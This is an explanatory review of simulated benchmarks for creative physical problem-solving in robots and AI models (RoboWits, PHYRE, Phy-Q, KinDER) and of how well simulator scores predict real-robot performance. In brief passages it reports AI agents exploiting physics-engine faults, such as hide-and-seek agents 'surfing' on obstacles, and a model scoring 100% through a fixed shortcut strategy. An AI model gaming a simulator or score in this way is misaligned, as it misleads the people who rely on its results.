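# Simulation-only benchmarks for physical problem-solving, and the difficulty of testing it on real robots

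## The problem and the terms needed to follow it

In artificial intelligence, creative problem solving means reaching a goal after the known methods have failed, by finding a new use for an object, a new action or a new way to see the problem. For example, a robot without a hammer might drive a nail with a rock. Researchers study this ability because robots in homes or at disaster sites will meet situations that nobody prepared them for. They mostly measure it in simulators, which compute how objects and robots move and what the robot's cameras would see. Simulated scores are easy to produce and compare, but they may not hold for a real arm and real objects.

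*RoboWits* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a set of simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. In one task, the robot must move a cube from the bottom of a deep, narrow cup to a green patch on the table, but its gripper is too wide to enter the cup. If the cup is loose, the robot can lift it and pour the cube out. If the cup is fixed to the table, the robot could scoop the cube out with a long spoon or, if the cube is light enough to float, add water until it rises within reach.

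To pose this problem in simulation, someone supplies a 3D model of each object and assigns it a material, a density and a coefficient of friction. A short script reads the cube's position directly from the simulator's memory to check whether the robot has succeeded. The computer can then run the scene as many times as needed, shifting and turning the objects a little each time. The spoon and the water behave according to the simulator's equations and the chosen coefficients. This is also the method's weakness, because simulators still cannot perfectly reproduce real contact between objects, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge.

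A physical test of the same problem needs a cup, a bolt and a cube that really floats. After every attempt, a person has to dry the table and reset the objects. No script can look up where the cube is, so a person or a camera has to judge the result, with some error. Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, drove a small wheeled robot around a laboratory and counted a run as successful if it stopped within 20 centimetres of its goal. Their laser-based positioning was off by about 7 centimetres on average. The robot's own wheel and motion sensors were off by about 40, which would have made the criterion useless. They also ended any run after 40 collisions to protect the robot. The advantage of a physical test is that the friction is real and does not have to be modelled.

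### Policies, trials and bodies

A robot's policy is the program that turns what it senses into its next movement. A trial is one attempt at a task from a set starting position, which researchers score as success, failure or partial progress. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, used for comparing systems. A film of one robot freeing one cube is not a benchmark, because nobody else can test their own system on it.

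Many current policies are vision-language-action models, or VLAs. Developers build them by extending a model trained on images and text so that it takes camera images and an instruction as input and outputs robot movements. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025), a review, counts a model as a VLA only if it generates the control commands directly, which excludes models that choose from a menu of ready-made skills. This distinction matters in the cup example because a menu that includes "scoop" gives away much of the solution. Lin and colleagues withhold a complete list of skills for this reason.

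Most VLAs cannot do an unfamiliar task straight away, so researchers usually fine-tune them on demonstrations. A person steers the robot through the task by remote control tens of times, and researchers continue the model's training on the recordings. *RoboWits* uses 50 demonstrations per task, all of the original version (the loose cup). It then tests the policy in 50 trials of that version and 20 of each altered one. A low score on the altered versions is hard to interpret because the policy may have failed to infer that it should scoop, or it may never have learned the movement.

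Embodiment is the particular body that a policy controls, meaning its arms, grippers, sensors and reach. It affects how difficult a task is. Taking the cube out of the cup, for example, is a puzzle for a robot with a wide gripper but easy for a hand with long thin fingers.

The reality gap is the set of differences between a simulator and the world, in physics, appearance, sensing and robot control. *Physical AI* (2026) sorts these differences by type of fault, because each type needs its own repair. There is a dynamics gap if the simulated spoon slides where the real one jams. Engineers can find it by replaying the same commands in simulation and on the real robot and comparing the responses. There is a distribution gap if real cups hold cubes in positions that the simulated trials never covered. It shows up when the results are split by condition. There is an objective gap if the scoring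 script counts something as success that would not be success in reality. The book's example is a part pushed to the right depth that would not stay put in a real fixture. For the cube, it might be a script that registers success as soon as the cube clears the rim, even though the spoon is about to drop it. All of these gaps grow during a trial, because the policy reacts to what the cameras show. A small error in one movement changes the next image, and so changes the next movement.

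### Transfer is one question and prediction another

The reality gap raises two questions that people often confuse. Sim-to-real transfer concerns whether a policy developed in simulation works on a physical robot. Predictive validity concerns whether scores in simulation predict scores on a physical robot, and it is a property of the test, not of the policy. Kadian and colleagues made this distinction explicit. They wrote that their question was about testing and required no view on where a policy should be trained. They wanted to know whether a method that beats another in simulation also beats it on the robot, and they cared less about how realistic a simulator looked.

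Some invented success rates show how far the two can come apart:

| | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1, simulated | 90% | 70% | 50% |
| Case 1, real | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Case 2, simulated | 82% | 80% | 78% |
| Case 2, real | 76% | 79% | 83% |

In case 1, transfer is very poor, since every policy loses at least two thirds of its success rate on the real robot. The simulator still ranks the three policies correctly, so a laboratory could use it to choose the best one. In case 2, every policy's real score is within six points of its simulated score, but the simulated ranking is the exact reverse of the real one.

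Researchers put numbers on this in several ways. Pearson correlation measures how closely the real scores follow a straight line when plotted against the simulated ones: it is 1 in case 1 and almost −1 in case 2. Mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) looks at the cost of a wrong ordering. With $R_i$ for the real success rate of policy $i$ and $S_i$ for its simulated one, the formula for $N$ policies is

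$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{j}\,|R_i - R_j|\cdot \mathbf{1}\big[(S_i < S_j) \neq (R_i < R_j)\big]$$

To calculate the MMRV, one finds, for each policy, the others that the simulator ranks on the wrong side of it, takes the largest difference in real success rate between that policy and any of them, and averages the results over all policies. Case 1 gives zero, which is perfect. Case 2 gives (7 + 4 + 7) / 3, or 6 percentage points. The correlation in case 2 looks very poor, but the MMRV is small because the policies are nearly equally good, so choosing the wrong one lowers the real success rate only slightly. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) notes that Pearson correlation becomes unstable when real success rates are close together, and gives this as a reason to report more than one measure.

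Milder versions of case 1 occur in practice. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026), policies scored slightly higher in the simulator than on the robot, but the two sets of scores rose and fell together across four tasks. The question of prediction can also arise without any transfer from simulated training. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024) tested whether a simulator could rank policies that had learned from real robots. The simulator ranked every policy correctly on all tasks but one.

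Simulation can also predict real performance poorly. Kadian and colleagues tested nine navigation models in a real laboratory and in a scanned copy of it, using the simulator settings of a public contest. The correlation between simulated and real success was only 0.18, mainly because simulated robots slid along walls when they hit them. The models had learned to cut corners this way, but a real robot stops when it touches a wall. Changing a few settings raised the correlation to 0.844. Low predictive validity can therefore sometimes be fixed, once physical trials have revealed it.

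### The 2022 survey

*Creative Problem Solving in Artificially Intelligent Agents* (Gizzi, Nair and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 51 papers, defines the problem in the form that later work starts from. An agent's conceptual space, $C_X$, consists of the states it can represent and the actions available to it. The agent cannot reach some goals with these states and actions, however well it plans. Creative problem solving is the process by which the agent transforms its current space into a new one, $C'_X = f(C_X)$, that contains something the old one lacked ($C'_X \nsubseteq C_X$) and makes the goal reachable.

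Gizzi and colleagues give the example of a robot in a room of nine squares. The robot can move around and push a box onto an empty square. Its goal is to be outside with the lights off, but the lights stay off only while something presses a switch, and the robot has no action for pressing switches. The solution is to push the box onto the switch. Gizzi and colleagues describe three ways to find it, taken from the philosopher Margaret Boden's account of creativity. The robot can explore, pushing the box around until it happens to land on the switch. It can combine what it already has, treating the box and switch as one composite object. Or it can transform its description of the problem, for instance by representing actions as forces, so that a box on a switch becomes a downward push.

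The definition makes scoring simple, because if the goal really was out of reach beforehand, any success is creative and no jury has to rate the solution's originality. But the tester has to know what the agent started with. That is feasible for a program whose author typed in its list of actions, but much less feasible for a VLA built on a model trained on a large part of the internet. Gizzi and colleagues already had trouble with this in their survey. They count using a Tupperware box as a soap dish as creative, but not using it to hold food, and they admit that they drew this line subjectively when they chose which papers to include.

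A second difficulty is that if any success counts, so does one that depends on a fault in the simulator. The survey lists OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents, which built forts out of boxes, as an example of creative tool use. Kadian and colleagues cite the same agents as a warning, because they also learned to exploit the physics engine and "surf" on top of obstacles. A test that rewards unusual solutions seems especially exposed to this problem, and a physical trial is the surest way to tell a creative solution from one that depends on a simulator fault.

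The survey distinguishes three ways to evaluate a method. Researchers can test it in simulation, which needs no hardware and yields many trials quickly. They can test it on a real robot, which is slower but includes real dynamics and noise. Or they can use a benchmark, so that different methods face the same test. A benchmark can also run on real robots, but Gizzi and colleagues found that the existing ones were "solely in simulation". They called it an open problem to design benchmarks that cover different domains of creative problem solving and can run on real robots. Their wording is a little loose, since their list includes written tests, such as one that asks for alternative uses of an object, but none of the benchmarks they list used a physical robot. Gizzi, Nair and colleagues kept the statement in the peer-reviewed version later that year.

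The methods were another matter. The survey ends with a table that classifies the papers by mode of evaluation and by what the agent changes in order to solve its problem. Without one duplicate it has 46 rows, a few of which stand for several papers by the same group. They divide as follows:

| What the agent changes | Real robot | Simulation | Benchmark | None given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
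| Terrain | 2 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Its own body | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Its actions | 6 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 16 | 27 | 2 | 1 |

About a third of the table's rows report work on physical robots. The count is approximate because the survey's text mentions a physical arm for one method that the table lists under simulation, and some of the "simulation" rows involve no simulated physics, only programs that analyse images of tools. Simulation is even more common among methods that learn by trial and error, with ten rows against three for physical robots, presumably because these methods need so many attempts.

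The groups behind the 16 physical rows each chose their own robot, objects and definition of success. In one row, a robot arm joins a screwdriver and a foam block to make a squeegee; in another, a mobile robot builds ramps out of soft bags to cross rough ground. The results therefore show that robots can do such things, but not which method works better. *RoboWits*, four years later, is again a simulated benchmark, although Lin and colleagues tried three of its 30 basic tasks on a real robot as a check.

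## Simulated puzzles, written tests and why simulation became the usual choice

Psychologists have long used real objects to test physical problem-solving in children, apes and birds. New Caledonian crows, for example, will drop heavy blocks into a tube of water to bring food within reach. In 2019 two groups turned this kind of test into computer games that both people and programs could play, with no robot in either game.

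### PHYRE

*PHYRE* (Bakhtin, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2019) simulates a vertical two-dimensional world of balls, bars, sticks and jars, with gravity, collisions and a little friction. The goal of each puzzle is to make two objects, such as a green ball and a blue ball, touch for at least three seconds. The solver sees a picture of the starting position and may add one red ball of any size anywhere there is room, but can't intervene once the simulation starts. If the attempt fails, the puzzle resets and the solver may try again, up to 100 times. A harder tier requires adding two balls.

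Each tier has 25 templates, and each template has 100 puzzles with the same goal but different starting arrangements. A system can be tested on new puzzles from the templates it trained on, or on templates that were not in its training set. The second test is closer to creative problem solving, because placements that worked in training may not work on the new templates.

The score rewards solvers that need few attempts. With $s_k$ for the percentage of puzzles solved within $k$ attempts, it is

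$$\text{AUCCESS} = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{100} w_k\, s_k}{\sum_{k=1}^{100} w_k}, \qquad w_k = \log(k+1) - \log k$$

The weights shrink quickly as $k$ grows. A system that solved every puzzle on the first attempt would score 100. One that always needed two attempts would score 85, and one that always needed ten would score 50.

The main baseline is a neural network that takes the picture and a proposed ball and predicts whether that ball will solve the puzzle. It ranks 10,000 candidate balls and tries the best ones first. It scored 77.6 on familiar templates and 36.8 on new ones, where a version that kept learning during the test scored 56.2. That last score somewhat overstates the version's performance, because it learned from up to 100 attempts at each earlier puzzle, even where the score credits only the first few.

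Later work has not clearly passed 56. In their survey *Benchmarks for Physical Reasoning AI*, Melnik, Schiewer and colleagues (2023) put the best published score on new templates at 56 and the second best at 42. They also noticed that most papers compare their results with those of the weaker version of the network. Parés-Morlans, Yi and colleagues (2025) did the same in *Causal-PIK*. Their program predicts the first effect of a placement and treats two placements as similar if they would push the same objects in the same direction at about the same speed, so a failed attempt counts against all similar placements. The program chooses among about 2.5 million placements instead of 10,000, which makes the problem harder. The researchers also had 50 people play, with ten attempts per puzzle.

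| Solver (one added ball, new templates) | Candidate placements | Attempts allowed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random placement, 2019 | unrestricted | 100 | 13.0 |
| Neural network, 2019 | 10,000 | 100 | 36.8 |
| The same, still learning during the test, 2019 | 10,000 | 100 | 56.2 |
| Causal-PIK, 2025 | about 2.5 million | 100 | 41.6 |
| Causal-PIK, 2025 | about 2.5 million | 10 | 24.8 |
| People, 2025 | unrestricted | 10 | 36.6 |

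People were well ahead of the program when both had ten attempts. The program's score of 41.6 is higher than the people's 36.6, but it had ten times as many attempts.

General-purpose models also did poorly in 2025. *DeepPHY* (Xu, Bu and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 vision-language models, which take images and text as input, on 1,000 PHYRE puzzles. It limited placement to 25 grid cells and five sizes, because such models were unreliable at giving exact coordinates. The best, OpenAI's o3, solved 23% of the puzzles within ten attempts, against about 8% for random choice. Much stronger models have come out since, so this figure is mainly of historical interest. Scores were already higher on I-PHYRE, a related set where the solver removes blocks at chosen moments so that a ball falls into a pit. On these, o3 solved 82% within ten attempts, although random choice solved 62%. *ICPRL* (Xu, Bu and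 colleagues, 2026) reached 93% with a model trained by trial and error on simulated puzzles.

PHYRE does not test most of what a robot has to do. The red ball appears wherever the solver chooses, so nothing has to carry it there. Colours mark which objects belong to the goal, which removes most of the difficulty of perception. The solver acts only once, before anything moves, so it never has to correct a movement under way.

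### The Virtual Tools game

Allen, Smith and Tenenbaum built a similar game to study how people improvise (*Rapid trial-and-error learning with simulation supports flexible tool use and physical reasoning*, 2019). The player has to get a red object into a green area by picking one of three unfamiliar tools and placing it somewhere in the scene. Gravity then acts on the scene. The goal is the same in every level, but the way to reach it changes. In one level the player has to set off a catapult, and in another they have to prop up a seesaw so that a ball can roll across.

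Allen and colleagues recruited 94 people online, who each played 14 of the first 20 levels and could give up on a level after two minutes. On average, people solved 81% of the levels they played and took 4.5 attempts per level. Solution rates ranged from 100% on the easiest level to 31% on the hardest.

To explain how people manage with so few attempts, Allen and colleagues wrote a program called "Sample, Simulate, Update". It first picks a movable object and a tool position above or below it, because a tool that touches nothing will change nothing. It then simulates that placement four times in a physics engine that varies collisions slightly on each run, since people's predictions of collisions are also imprecise. It rates the placement by how much closer the red object gets to the green area than it would have without a tool. If the rating is high enough, the program makes that move in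 the game. If it has tried about five placements in simulation without finding a good one, it plays the best so far. After each result, simulated or real, it shifts its later choices towards the tools and positions that did well.

The program averaged 4.24 attempts per level and the people 4.48. The same levels tended to be hard for both, with a correlation across levels of 0.71 for the number of attempts and 0.86 for solution rates. Removing any one of the program's three parts made the match with people worse. A neural network with no physics engine, trained on 4,500 randomly generated levels, did barely better than chance. Allen and colleagues then tested 50 new players on ten new levels without retuning the program, and the correlations rose to 0.85 and 0.95, but the updating step no longer made a reliable difference.

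This is good evidence that people solve such puzzles by something like guided guessing and mental simulation. It is weaker evidence that the method would work on a robot because, as Melnik and colleagues point out, the program uses the game's own engine with some noise added. A robot has no such copy of the world. Allen and colleagues also describe two levels that the program can hardly solve. In one, a tool fits exactly into a hole. Many people notice this quickly, but the program can detect the fit only by simulating it and succeeds 10% of the time. The other requires working backwards from the goal to an intermediate step, and the program succeeds 8% of the time.

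By 2025 programs had overtaken the average player. On the 20 original levels, with ten attempts and PHYRE's scoring formula, Causal-PIK scored 65, Allen and colleagues' program 58 and people 53. But Parés-Morlans and colleagues had trained Causal-PIK's predictor on ten variations of each level, so the puzzles were less new to it than to the human players. Like Allen and colleagues' program, Causal-PIK also made nine trial runs in a noisy simulator, which did not count as attempts.

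Allen and colleagues left out grasping and handling to isolate the question of which object to use and where, so a player with the right idea cannot fail by dropping the tool.

### Phy-Q and the written tests

Xue, Pinto and colleagues (2021) argue in *Phy-Q as a Measure for Physical Reasoning Intelligence* that PHYRE scores mix physical reasoning with precision, because a solver may understand what has to happen and still need many attempts to hit the right spot. They add that a failure on a new template is hard to interpret, since the training templates may never have contained the rule it requires. Their benchmark, Phy-Q, uses a research copy of the video game Angry Birds, in which the player fires birds from a slingshot to destroy pigs. An aiming aid removes most of the need for precision. The benchmark covers 15 physical scenarios, including rolling, bouncing, clearing a path, finding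 the weak point of a structure and passing up an easy target to reach more later. Each scenario has two to eight templates that can be solved with the same general rule, so a system can learn the rule on some and apply it to others.

Volunteers solved nearly every level within five attempts and needed 1.86 on average. On the Phy-Q scale, where 0 is random play and 100 is the average person, the best program, Bambirds, scored 14. Bambirds is a former contest winner that follows hand-written rules. Programs that learned by trial and error passed about 24% to 33% of levels from templates they had practised on, but only 9% to 14% of levels from new templates in the same scenario, even though the same rule applied. Melnik and colleagues found no later attempts at Phy-Q by the end of 2023. On a different set of 34 Angry Birds levels, the best model that Xu and colleagues tested in 2025 passed 41%,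 while a human player passed 65%.

Phy-Q allows several shots, so the solver can react to the result of the previous one. The solver chooses where to release the bird and when to trigger its special power, but it has no body to control. It can also request the exact outline of every object in the scene.

*MacGyver* (Tian, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) uses written problems instead of a simulator. Each of its more than 1,600 problems describes a predicament and the objects at hand, and the solver replies with a plan in words. Written problems can cover a much wider range of situations than a puzzle game because they don't require programming the physics. But nobody carries out the plans, so a reader has to judge whether they would work. Tian and colleagues found that language models tended to fail by proposing physically impossible steps.

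Newer tests add pictures. In *Beyond APIs* (2026), a model sees an image of a workshop, kitchen or similar place and has to name the tools for a job. The best model got the answer exactly right for 21% of the requests and a human annotator for 38%. The annotator scored 75% on subjects they knew well, so the test partly measures knowledge of particular trades. *PhysToolBench* (2025) includes tasks where no standard tool is available and the model has to repurpose or combine other objects. *ToolDex* (2026) tested whether models could name a suitable tool and, separately, whether they could mark its place in the picture. Google's Gemini models and the Qwen models often named a plausible tool but drew the box around it wrongly, so a robot acting on the answer would reach for the wrong spot.

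### Many narrow tests or one realistic one

Melnik and colleagues compared 16 benchmarks of physical reasoning. The solver acts in only five of them, the three games above and two benchmarks in which it pushes objects around. In the other eleven, it looks at images or videos and makes a prediction or answers a question, such as whether a stack of blocks will fall, whether a film shows something impossible, or where the blocks would have ended up if one had started elsewhere. Melnik and colleagues left out most robotics benchmarks because those concentrate on other skills, such as navigation and control.

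Xue and colleagues argue for using a set of narrow tests together rather than one test that imitates the real world. A realistic test involves many physical concepts at once, so developers cannot tell from a bad score which ones the system failed to grasp. Narrow tests give a separate score for each concept, and developers can begin with a small group of related concepts. In the annual Angry Birds contest for AI programs, for example, levels usually combine several scenarios, which Xue and colleagues say kept developers from finding out which ones their programs could not handle.

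The argument depends on separate skills adding up to the combined one, and some evidence suggests they may not. In one DeepPHY task, a model correctly described how a simulated arm should swing towards a green object but then failed to give the motor commands to move the arm there. Xue and colleagues cite earlier work in which better predictions of motion did not always lead to better choices of action. Most of the 16 benchmarks test only prediction.

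None of the five interactive benchmarks requires the solver to discover an object's properties by acting on it, which is also a gap that matters for improvisation. Melnik and colleagues distinguish properties that show in a single image, such as size, from properties that show only when objects interact, such as a mass unrelated to size. By their classification, only two of the 16 benchmarks involve the second kind, and in both the solver just watches. A robot facing the cube in the cup might have to pour in some water to learn whether the cube floats.

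One of the eleven, ShapeStacks, included photographs of real objects. Its best baseline predicted whether a stack was stable about as accurately for photographs of real cubes (75%) as for simulated cubes (78%). When the data also included cylinders and spheres, accuracy rose to 85% in simulation and fell to 66% on the photographs. The higher simulated score therefore came with the lower real one, although two comparisons are weak evidence of a pattern.

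### Why researchers choose simulation

The learning methods used on PHYRE need too many attempts to train on physical puzzles, although a laboratory could in principle build the puzzles out of wood and drop real balls into them. Bakhtin and colleagues trained their network on 100,000 simulated actions for each of 2,000 training puzzles, or 200 million attempts in total. At two minutes per attempt, a single physical set-up would take about 760 years. Simulators can also run faster than real time. Phy-Q runs its game at up to 50 times normal speed, with many copies running at once.

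Simulators are also attractive because they reset exactly. After a failed attempt in PHYRE, every object returns to the same position, and the same action always has the same result. Two systems therefore face the same puzzle, and neither can benefit from slight differences in how somebody put the blocks back. However, a solver can succeed by repeating something that happened to work. In a simulated billiards task, GPT-4o-mini scored 100% by always hitting the ball at full power along the most direct path, a result that Xu and colleagues themselves call misleading. To guard against such flukes, Bakhtin and colleagues made sure that every PHYRE puzzle has a solution that still works when the ball is half a pixel off. The scene is 256 pixels wide, so on a board one metre across this margin would be about two millimetres, and some of the solutions might be hard to repeat with real balls.

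A script can do the scoring, as it can for the simulated cube in the cup. Here it checks whether two objects have touched for three seconds.

Every laboratory can also download the same software, which in PHYRE's case includes ten fixed ways of dividing the puzzles into training and test sets. But research groups have changed the number of placements the solver can choose from. Some allow 2.5 million, and others allow 10,000, 1,000 or 125. *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces* (2026) used a grid of 64 cells and three sizes, which makes 192 options. Scores from these versions are not directly comparable.

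Simulation is also safer. A system that learns by trial and error will try many bad actions first, and in a simulator these damage nothing. A simulated robot can hit a wall repeatedly without the collision limit that Kadian and colleagues needed for their real one.

Testing on a real robot takes a long time even when no training takes place on it. The main results table of KinDER, a simulated benchmark for robots, covers 13 methods in 8 environments, with 250 trials for each combination, or 26,000 trials in total. If a physical trial took two minutes, including the time to put the objects back, one robot would need about 870 hours, or nearly 22 working weeks of 40 hours. Ten trials per combination would take only 35 hours, but the success rates would be much less precise. Adding a fourteenth method to the full table would take another 2,000 trials, or 67 hours, and the robot, objects and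 lighting would have to be the same as for the first thirteen.

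## Simulated robots facing tool-use and improvisation tasks

In the puzzle games, a tool appears wherever the player wants it. Two benchmarks from 2026 give the solver a simulated robot, so the solver must choose the right object and also get the robot to reach, hold and move it. KinDER divides physical reasoning into separate challenges and uses them to compare methods from several branches of robotics. RoboWits, the source of the cube-in-the-cup example, tests improvisation more directly by altering tasks so that the practised solution may no longer work.

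### KinDER's environments

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) built the 25 environments in *KinDER* around five challenges. They looked for problems that robotics researchers often study in one-off set-ups but that existing benchmarks cover poorly. None of the 17 earlier benchmarks they compared covers all five challenges.

| Challenge | What the robot has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Basic spatial relations | Put objects beside, behind or in front of others | Arrange objects around a bowl |
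| Moving several objects without gripping them | Push, sweep or scoop | Sweep small objects into a drawer |
| Tool use | Move one object with another | Press a distant button with a stick |
| Combinatorial geometric constraints | Work in tight spaces, where every extra object adds possible collisions | Fit long rods into a cupboard |
| Dynamic constraints | Control speed, balance and momentum | Toss an object over a barrier into a bin |

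Each environment generates a new arrangement at every reset, so a robot can't succeed by memorising one. In the cupboard task, for example, the shelves move, so a rod may no longer fit where it did before.

The simulator describes each scene as a list of objects, each with numerical properties. The robot's include the position of its base, its arm joint angles and how far its gripper has closed. A hook's include its position, orientation, velocity and outer dimensions. A method that reads this list doesn't have to recognise a hook in an image or estimate how far away it is. Huang and colleagues wanted to separate physical reasoning from perception. The format also makes it easy to vary the number of objects. Methods that need images can use simulated camera views instead.

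Eleven of the environments, six flat and five three-dimensional, are kinematic, meaning they track where things are but don't model forces, velocities or accelerations. In the flat ones, the robot is a disc with an extending arm and a suction pad. When the suction is on, anything next to the pad becomes rigidly attached to the robot. The program works out where a movement would take everything and cancels the movement if it would cause a collision. Nothing slips or falls over. The other 14 environments use physics engines and model velocities and accelerations.

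The choice of physics changes which solutions exist. In two of the flat environments, the robot has to place a block on a surface that other blocks may be covering. In the kinematic version, it has to pick up each obstacle and put it elsewhere, because the simulator cancels any attempt to shove one aside. In the version with forces, it can sometimes shove the obstacles aside while holding the block.

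### What the 13 methods scored

Huang and colleagues ran 13 methods on eight of the 25 environments. A method called bilevel planning had the highest average success rate, 0.57. It first searches through skills that people wrote in advance for a sequence that should reach the goal, such as picking up a book and placing it on a shelf. It then looks for the details that make each step possible, such as where to grip the book, and backtracks when it finds none.

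The table gives success rates for bilevel planning and four other methods. The second method is OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which chooses from the same skills as bilevel planning after seeing worked examples. The third tries ten sequences of movements in an exact copy of the simulator before each step, then begins the best one. The fourth is π0.5, a vision-language-action model (VLA) from Physical Intelligence, fine-tuned on demonstrations. The fifth is a policy that learned from the same demonstrations but without the VLA's earlier training on robot data.

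| Environment | Bilevel planning | GPT-5.2 with examples | Trial in the simulator | VLA | Demonstrations only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive to a region (flat, kinematic) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Press a button, perhaps with a stick (flat, kinematic) | 0.99 | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| Place a block despite an obstacle (flat, with forces) | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
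| Pull a block out with a hook (flat, with forces) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.00 |
| Drive to a goal (3D, kinematic) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Move a box and two objects to a table (3D, kinematic) | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Put an object on a tight shelf (3D, with forces) | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| Sweep five objects into a drawer (3D, with forces) | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
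| Average | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.24 |

GPT-5.2 averaged 0.34 without worked examples. Adding images of the scene didn't change its average, whether or not it had worked examples. A planner that chains learned skills averaged 0.26, and the demonstrations-only policy reached 0.25 when it also received the object list. Two methods that learned by trial and error averaged 0.13 and 0.02. The last of the 13 methods searched like the simulator-trial method, but in a model of the physics that it had learned from demonstrations. It averaged 0.08, so most of the simulator-trial method's 0.32 came from searching in the simulator itself, and a physical robot has no equivalent to search in.

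Bilevel planning averages 0.57 overall, but 0.86 on the four kinematic environments and 0.28 on the four with forces, where nearly all its success comes from the shelf environment. In two of the eight environments, the robot only has to drive somewhere with nothing in the way. The planner's success rate also falls as problems get larger, from 99% with one button to press to 26% with three and zero with ten.

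The planner is also very sensitive to error. When Huang and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to its information about the scene, its success on the button task fell from 1.00 to 0.22. The same amount of noise in its movements cut success to 0.41. Real sensors and motors always have some error, so the planner's simulated score is probably a poor guide to its performance on a physical robot without further work.

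In the hook task, five obstacles surround the block, and the robot has to grip the hook and use it to pull the block down onto a wall. The VLA succeeded in 43% of trials, and no other method succeeded in more than 1%. Huang and colleagues found this surprising because the flat drawings look nothing like the images the VLA had learned from before fine-tuning. The demonstrations alone can't explain the result, since the policy that learned only from them scored zero.

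But those demonstrations showed the robot using the hook. In Gizzi and colleagues' terms, the VLA already had the action that reaches the goal, so the 43% measures how well it handles a tool, not whether it would think of using one. The same objection applies to bilevel planning if its hand-written skills include pressing a button with a stick. Huang and colleagues say that the amount of engineering a method needs is as important as its other scores but hard to measure.

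The VLA did much worse on the drawer task, where it opened the drawer in 1% of trials. The demonstrations-only policy opened it in 87%, picked up the sweeping tool in 74%, swept in at least some of the objects in 22% and finished in 14%. Both tasks involve tools, but the two policies rank in the opposite order on them, so a single "tool use" score would be a poor measure of either policy.

### How RoboWits generates its tasks

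Writing improvisation tasks by hand is slow, so Lin and colleagues had AI models do most of the writing. One model proposes a seed task, the original from which other versions derive. It writes an instruction, a list of objects, a possible solution and an explanation of why the task needs reasoning. The instruction states the goal but not the method. For example, it may say only to pick up a bank card from a flat surface, though the robot might have to slide the card to the edge first.

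The generator describes objects by the properties that matter for the task. In the cube task, it specifies a rigid, movable container that is tall and thin, with an opening too narrow for the gripper. A cup, a bottle or a vase would meet this description.

A second model, the verifier, then checks whether the simulator can represent everything in the proposed task, whether two arms with simple grippers could carry out the solution, and whether a much easier solution would make the task pointless. It rejects tasks that fail any of these checks and rates the difficulty of the rest from 1 to 5.

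A third model applies one of three mutations to each accepted task. A pivot blocks the current solution by changing or removing as few objects as possible, and adds something that makes a different solution possible. A trap adds an object that looks useful but isn't, such as a board that seems rigid but bends. An add mutation puts irrelevant objects in the scene. The verifier checks each altered task and sends faulty ones back with comments, for up to three rounds. Altered tasks that are accepted join the pool, and the model can alter them again.

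The family that grew from the cube task shows how this works:

| Version | Starts from | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | – | The cube lies in a loose, narrow cup | The robot can pour it out |
| Pivot 1 | Seed | The cup is fixed, and there is a long spoon with a small head | The robot can scoop the cube out |
| Pivot 2 | Seed | The cup is fixed, the cube is light, and there is a cup of water | The robot can float the cube up |
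| Pivot 3 | Pivot 2 | A tank that the robot can't pour from replaces the cup of water, and there is a ladle | The robot can carry water with the ladle |
| Trap 1 | Pivot 1 | There is also a large spoon | It won't fit through the opening |
| Trap 2 | Seed | There is also a cup of water | Using it is slower and harder |
| Trap 3 | Seed | There is also a wooden skewer | It can't pierce the rigid cube |

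"Add" mutations then place objects such as a plate, a remote control, a lemon or a wrench around any of these versions. Other families work the same way. On their project page, Lin and colleagues show one mutation that replaces the robot's pushing tool and another that fixes a coaster in place.

Only a pivot blocks the old solution. The instructions for traps and add mutations forbid removing or changing anything already in the scene, so a robot can ignore the new object, repeat what it practised and still succeed, unless the mutation started from a pivot. A score averaged over all mutations therefore mixes tests of improvisation with tests of resistance to distraction.

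Lin and colleagues' benchmark has 208 tasks, built from 30 seed tasks. Tasks built from the same seed share a goal, so 30 scoring scripts cover the benchmark, and people checked each script. The scripts record success and give partial credit for progress.

Some of the tasks require the robot to act on an object to learn its properties, which the older interactive benchmarks never do. In one, a wooden cube and a metal cube look alike, and the robot has to add water to see which one floats. In another, it slides a row of leaning chopsticks further onto a board to find out which ones have their heavy end on the board.

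To check the quality of the tasks, three people tried a sample of 60 by steering the simulated robot. They solved all 60, averaging 1.5 to 2.5 attempts depending on the type of task. They judged 58 free of shortcuts. In five tasks they found the intended solution infeasible, so they must have solved those another way. Their success also shows that the robot's arms and grippers are good enough for the tasks, at least with a person in control.

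### RoboWits results

Lin and colleagues tested each system on ten of the seed tasks and their mutations. They trained three policies on the demonstrations: ACT, which is not pretrained, and two pretrained VLAs, π0 and π0.5. In the main evaluation, the best fine-tuned results were about 13% on seed tasks and 10% on mutations. The table gives the averages of three later runs of the evaluation, which included more trials of each mutation.

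| System | Seed tasks | Mutations |
|---|---|---|
| ACT | 10.3% | 4.5% |
| π0 | 11.9% | 7.2% |
| π0.5 | 12.3% | 8.1% |
| GPT-4o directing a scripted controller, with object states given | 9.3% | 8.1% |
| GPT-4o with object states given and error-free actions | 57.4% | 41.7% |

The fine-tuned models' averages depend heavily on one task, in which the robot must topple a row of blocks like dominoes so that the last one lands on a target. π0.5 succeeded at this task 81% of the time, which accounts for about two thirds of its average over the ten seed tasks. It averaged below 5% on the other nine.

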